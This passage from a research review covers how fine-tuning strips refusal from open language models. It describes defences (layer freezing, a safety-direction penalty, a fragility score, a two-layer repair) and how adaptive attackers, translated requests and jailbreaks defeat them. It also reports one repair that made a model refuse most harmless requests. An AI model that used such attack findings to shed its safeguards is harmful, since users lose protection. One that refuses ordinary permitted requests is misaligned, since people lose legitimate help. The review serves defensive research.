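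|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Refusal collapsed as completely as it had with no layers frozen. The last two columns show some benefit from freezing. It reduced unsafe replies in every model, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect, so the position of the frozen layers mattered.

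The two measures differ because the refusal count includes only replies that contain set phrases. With layers frozen, 30 per cent of the replies contained no such phrase but still counted as safe, up from 7 per cent. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. One reply repeated a request for a program to steal a company's data and added that this would be illegal and unethical, which most people would call a refusal. "Near zero" therefore overstates the failure somewhat, especially for OLMo-2-13B, but hardly at all for Llama, where about nine replies in ten were unsafe.

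The researchers also froze the safety layers that Li and colleagues had reported for four other models. After training on harmful examples, these models refused between 0 and 19 per cent of harmful requests, and freezing an equally wide band higher in the network worked about as well. Li and colleagues had measured a clear benefit with different training data, so the benefit of freezing layers seems to depend heavily on the training data.

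### Where the damage moves

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers varied how many layers they froze and measured the recovery depth each time.

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–11 | 15–18 |
| 0–17 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

When the original site was still trainable, most of the damage happened there. Once the frozen layers covered it, the damage moved much deeper.

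Part of this shift is unavoidable. Frozen layers are identical to those of the original model, so patching them changes nothing, and the recovery depth must lie above the frozen region. In Tulu, the researchers froze layers 0 to 15, and the depth moved from 15 to 17, about as little as it could. In OLMo-2-13B, it moved from 19 to 22 or 23. Only Llama's depth moved to about ten layers past the frozen region, so "relocation" describes Llama much better than the other models.

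A test in the opposite direction supports the result for Llama. The researchers took activations from the model they had fine-tuned with layers 0 to 17 frozen and patched them into the original model. Patching at layers 28, 30 and 31 eliminated refusal, whereas activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal at 70 to 85 per cent.

A defender needs to know which layers training could damage, but recovery depth only shows where one round of training did. A refusal has to pass through every later layer before it reaches the output, so changing any of several layers may be enough to stop it. Hase and colleagues found a similar problem when editing facts.

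### When freezing helps

Freezing protected refusal against a handful of harmful examples. With five examples, Llama still refused 91 to 96 per cent of harmful requests, compared with at most 5 per cent when nothing was frozen and 16 to 24 per cent when the layers at the other end of the network were frozen. Llama's protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all of its refusal, while Tulu and Qwen kept between a fifth and three fifths.

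The same limit appeared when harmful examples were mixed into useful data. When five of 100 examples were harmful, the partly frozen Llama model refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests and still learned its intended task. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. Freezing could therefore protect a company whose customer has accidentally included a few harmful examples in a dataset, but it would not stop a customer who can add ten more.

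The two OLMo models were also unusually resistant when almost all layers were frozen. With 100 harmful examples and only the last two layers trainable, OLMo-2-7B kept refusing 33 to 50 per cent of harmful requests, and OLMo-2-13B 71 to 78 per cent. With only the last layer trainable, the figures rose to 66 to 73 per cent and 90 to 96 per cent. The other four models refused at most 13 per cent in either case. Lee and colleagues do not establish why OLMo differs. A model with only one or two trainable layers may also learn little of what its customer wants, and the test with mixed data was run only on Llama with the 18 layers frozen.

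Protecting only a band in the middle of a network leaves refusal vulnerable to changes in the layers below it as well as those above. When only the first four layers could change, refusal still fell to 32 per cent or less in all six models.

### Five checks

Lee and colleagues also tried repairing models after fine-tuning. They split the update that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into components ordered by size, then removed the two largest. This restored refusal to between 76 and 100 per cent in four models. In Llama, however, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and training designed to defeat it left refusal at zero.

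The paper turns these failures into five checks for any proposed protection:

1. **Tell the attacker.** Freezing and the two-component repair both ended at zero refusal once the attacker knew about them.
2. **Report a range.** The freeze in Llama worked at five harmful examples and failed at 100, so a single result would mislead in either direction.
3. **Test harmless requests.** One repair brought Qwen's refusal of harmful requests back to 98 per cent, but the model also refused 66 per cent of plainly harmless ones. The original refused none of these.
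4. **Use a matched control.** Another repair projected the update onto directions associated with alignment. Against attackers who had adapted to the two-component repair, simply shrinking the update by the same amount worked equally well.
5. **Give the defender a warning sign.** A detector meant to identify models that the two-component repair could not fix caught only three of 14.

Most studies of safety layers omit the first check. The evidence behind all five checks comes from one type of training and one source of harmful examples, with at most 100 examples per run, and several tests used only Llama. Particular defences might perform differently in broader tests, though more harmful data would presumably make the defender's task harder.

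### Penalising movement along a safety direction

A developer can limit what weight changes do to activations instead of limiting which weights can change. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used layer geometry to decide where to apply such a limit. They were concerned that training on harmless reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and code, can make a model less safe even when no one is attacking it.

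Safety fell while reasoning was preserved in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. This pattern did not appear in two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, in models from two other families, or in the 3B model when it was trained on a different dataset.

To choose layers, the researchers computed CKA between each layer's activations before and after training, once for 300 harmful prompts and once for 300 harmless ones. Their CKA ratio is

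r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that training changed the layer more on harmful prompts. At layer 23 of the 3B model, the two CKA scores were 0.819 and 0.920, so r was 0.181/0.080, or about 2.3. The researchers selected layers 20–26 of 36 in this model and layers 15–19 of 28 in the 7B model.

The peak in the 7B model is less distinctive than this suggests. Layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 had ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, almost the same as those of layers 15 and 16. The researchers discount the early layers because their activations changed little overall. That is reasonable, but it means they did not choose the band by the ratio alone. They also used ordinary CKA, which is inflated in small samples, and the inflation may differ between the harmful and harmless prompts.

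Zhu and colleagues then trained two probes at every layer. One distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, and was about 98 per cent accurate both before and after the model's training. The other predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with a harmful request. After the model's training, this probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers conclude that the model still encodes whether a prompt is harmful but no longer uses that information to decide whether to refuse.

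The probe's accuracy collapsed, but the models gave harmful answers to only 20 to 25 per cent of the requests, so refusal did not fall to chance, contrary to the paper's introduction. Even before training, the second probe had only a small margin over simple guessing. At layer 18 of the 3B model, where it first beat guessing, it scored 0.923 against 0.917, a difference of about two prompts.

The decision may also have moved to a later token. After training, the models often wrote a long chain of thought. In the 3B model, 42 per cent of the replies with such a chain were harmful, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. If the chain determines the outcome, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found in other reasoning models, a probe on the prompt should predict it poorly.

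The penalty uses a safety direction s at each layer, the difference between average activations after a standard refusal and after a compliant reply to the same harmful request. The movement along this direction during training is

d = (h after − h before) · s

The researchers added the average of d² over the chosen layers to the training loss. Squaring d penalises movement towards refusal as much as movement away from it. They computed the penalty on the reasoning examples, so the training used no harmful requests.

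The table gives the results as percentages. SafetyBench tests knowledge of safety with multiple-choice questions, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and penalised layers | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 |
| 3B, no penalty | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 |
| 3B, layers 20–26 | 18.7 | 62.8 | 26.8 |
| 3B, layers 19–32 | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 |
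| 7B, before training | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 |
| 7B, no penalty | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 |
| 7B, layers 15–19 | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 |
| 7B, layers 15–23 | 19.3 | 79.1 | 29.9 |

In the 7B model, the first choice of layers was enough. In the 3B model, the penalty nearly eliminated movement in layers 20–26, but average movement in the later layers stayed at about −3.0, compared with −2.8 without a penalty. Zhu and colleagues call this compensation, though "persistence" might be more accurate, since the later layers moved about as much without the penalty. Compensation did occur when they penalised only layers 20 and 21, as movement in the next five layers became 2.8 times as large. Extending the penalty to layers 19–32 restored safety.

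Widening the penalty did not always help. In the 7B model, extending it to layers where the CKA ratio was mostly below 1 increased harmful answers from 11.3 to 19.3 per cent and more than doubled the movement in the next layer. This gives some support for using the ratio as a boundary. But the researchers used the same harmful requests to decide when to stop widening and to measure the final results, so the success in the 3B model needs to be confirmed on new requests. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen layers would show how much the ratio contributed.

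The penalty had mixed effects on reasoning. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7B model scored 15.0 per cent with the penalty and 10.8 without it, while the 3B model scored 3.8 per cent with it and 5.8 without. On GPQA, both models scored 3 to 4 points lower with the penalty than without it. Each GPQA score has a standard error of about 2 points, so these losses are uncertain.

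The penalty also worked differently in the two models. In the 3B model, every reply now included a chain of thought, and the harmful share of these replies fell from 42 to 10 per cent. In the 7B model, the harmful share of replies with a chain of thought hardly changed, but the model wrote a chain in only 18 per cent of its replies, down from 60. Much of the 7B model's safety may therefore have come from suppressing the chains of thought that the reasoning data had trained it to write.

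### A fragility score

*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), led by the same two researchers as the freezing study, proposes a Geometric Fragility Score for predicting which models will lose refusal most easily when fine-tuned. The score uses activations from a chat model and its base model, so developers can compare models before fine-tuning any of them.

At each layer, the method finds the direction v along which activations vary much more in the chat model than in the base model. It measures the gap d between harmful and benign prompts along v, as Cohen's d, and compares v with the ordinary refusal direction r. For a model with L layers, the score is

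GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) |d| (1 − |cos(v, r)|), summed over layers ℓ = 1 to L

A layer halfway through the network with d = 3 and a cosine of 0.2 adds 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2 to the score. A model scores high if the two kinds of prompt are far apart in late layers along a direction unrelated to r. A high score is meant to indicate fragile refusal.

The weights ℓ/L add up to (L + 1)/2, which is 16.5 for 32 layers and 24.5 for 48. Two models of these depths with identical layer profiles would differ in score by almost 50 per cent just because one is deeper.

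The researchers tested the score by fine-tuning seven models on up to 200 harmless examples. Of the five models that had been safe beforehand, four complied with every harmful request in the test after 200 examples. The fifth, Gemma-2-9B, complied with 68 per cent on average and had the lowest score of the five.

With five models, the one with the lowest score would be the exception one time in five by chance. Gemma had also complied with every harmful request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, so it is hard to call its refusal robust. The result for Tulu-3-8B, which had the highest score, is slightly more encouraging, though it comes from a single training run. After only five examples, Tulu complied with 80 per cent of harmful requests, while the other models complied with at most 4 per cent.

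Dividing each score by its total weight leaves Tulu highest and Gemma lowest, so depth does not explain these two results. Depth does affect the order of the models between them, since Qwen2.5-14B drops from second to fourth.

What the score measures is also unclear. When the researchers removed v at the layer with the clearest separation, refusal fell clearly in only one of six models. The direction used in the score usually has little control over refusal, at least at that layer.

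*SKIN-DEEP* reports that four models from different families arranged the same prompts in similar ways at their peak layers, as measured by CKA, but that these layers were at different depths. Some of the similarity is expected, because any model that separates harmful from benign prompts will produce the same two broad groups. In a separate group of eight chat models, the peak ranged from the first layer of 32 to the 31st. This variation is a reason not to copy a protected band from one family to another at the same relative depth.

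### Repairing two layers after training

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, wait until fine-tuning is over and then repair two layers. To choose them, they return to the original model, strengthen or weaken one layer at a time, and count over-refusals. If a layer's weights are multiplied by 1 + α or 1 − α, giving c⁺ and c⁻ refusals, its score is the larger value of

(c⁺ − c⁻) / α

for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. The sign shows whether strengthening the layer makes refusal more or less common.

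In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 scored +200 and layer 12 scored −185. Layers 10 and 8 also had large scores of opposite sign. Li and colleagues had scaled whole bands of layers together, which would hide such differences. If neighbouring layers push refusal in opposite directions, a "safety band" may contain layers that work against refusal.

Zhang and colleagues train a small add-on for the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe replies. The system compares each request's activation with those of known harmful and benign prompts, and applies the add-on only if the request looks harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced unsafe replies from an average of 11.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. The rate stayed below 0.5 per cent even when all the training data were harmful.

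The choice of layers explains little of the improvement. After fine-tuning, 49.4 per cent of Mistral-7B's replies were unsafe. Repairing the two selected layers reduced this to 0.1 per cent, and repairing other layers reduced it to 0.2 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures after repair were 0.2 and 0.9 per cent, a larger difference but still under one percentage point. Most of the benefit seems to come from the new safety training and the switch that keeps it from affecting ordinary requests.

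Other methods also rank the layers differently. Of the five layers this method ranked highest in Llama, one other method had two among its top layers, and two more methods had none.

The switch is the method's weak point. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5 per cent of replies were unsafe, compared with 66.8 per cent without the repair. Against handwritten jailbreaks, the benefit was less than three percentage points. The main experiments vary the amount of harmful training data but not what the attacker knows about the defence, so the method has yet to undergo the first of the five checks.

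### What makes a protection less fragile

When the provider intervenes matters more than which layer it chooses. If it freezes layers before training, training works around them through the weights that can still change. If it repairs the model afterwards, the damage is already done and it can test the result. This advantage is limited because an attacker who can predict the repair can prepare for it, as the two-component repair showed.

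It also helps to measure the effect of training beyond the protected layers. The safety-direction penalty succeeded in the 3B model only after the researchers checked later layers and found that movement had continued there. A developer who checked only the penalised layers would have seen almost no movement and wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

All these methods assume that the defender controls the training or the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can train without the freeze or the penalty and skip the repair. For a company that keeps control of the weights, the best-supported approach is to use the located band to limit accidental damage from a few harmful examples, then test the model's replies to both harmful and harmless requests.
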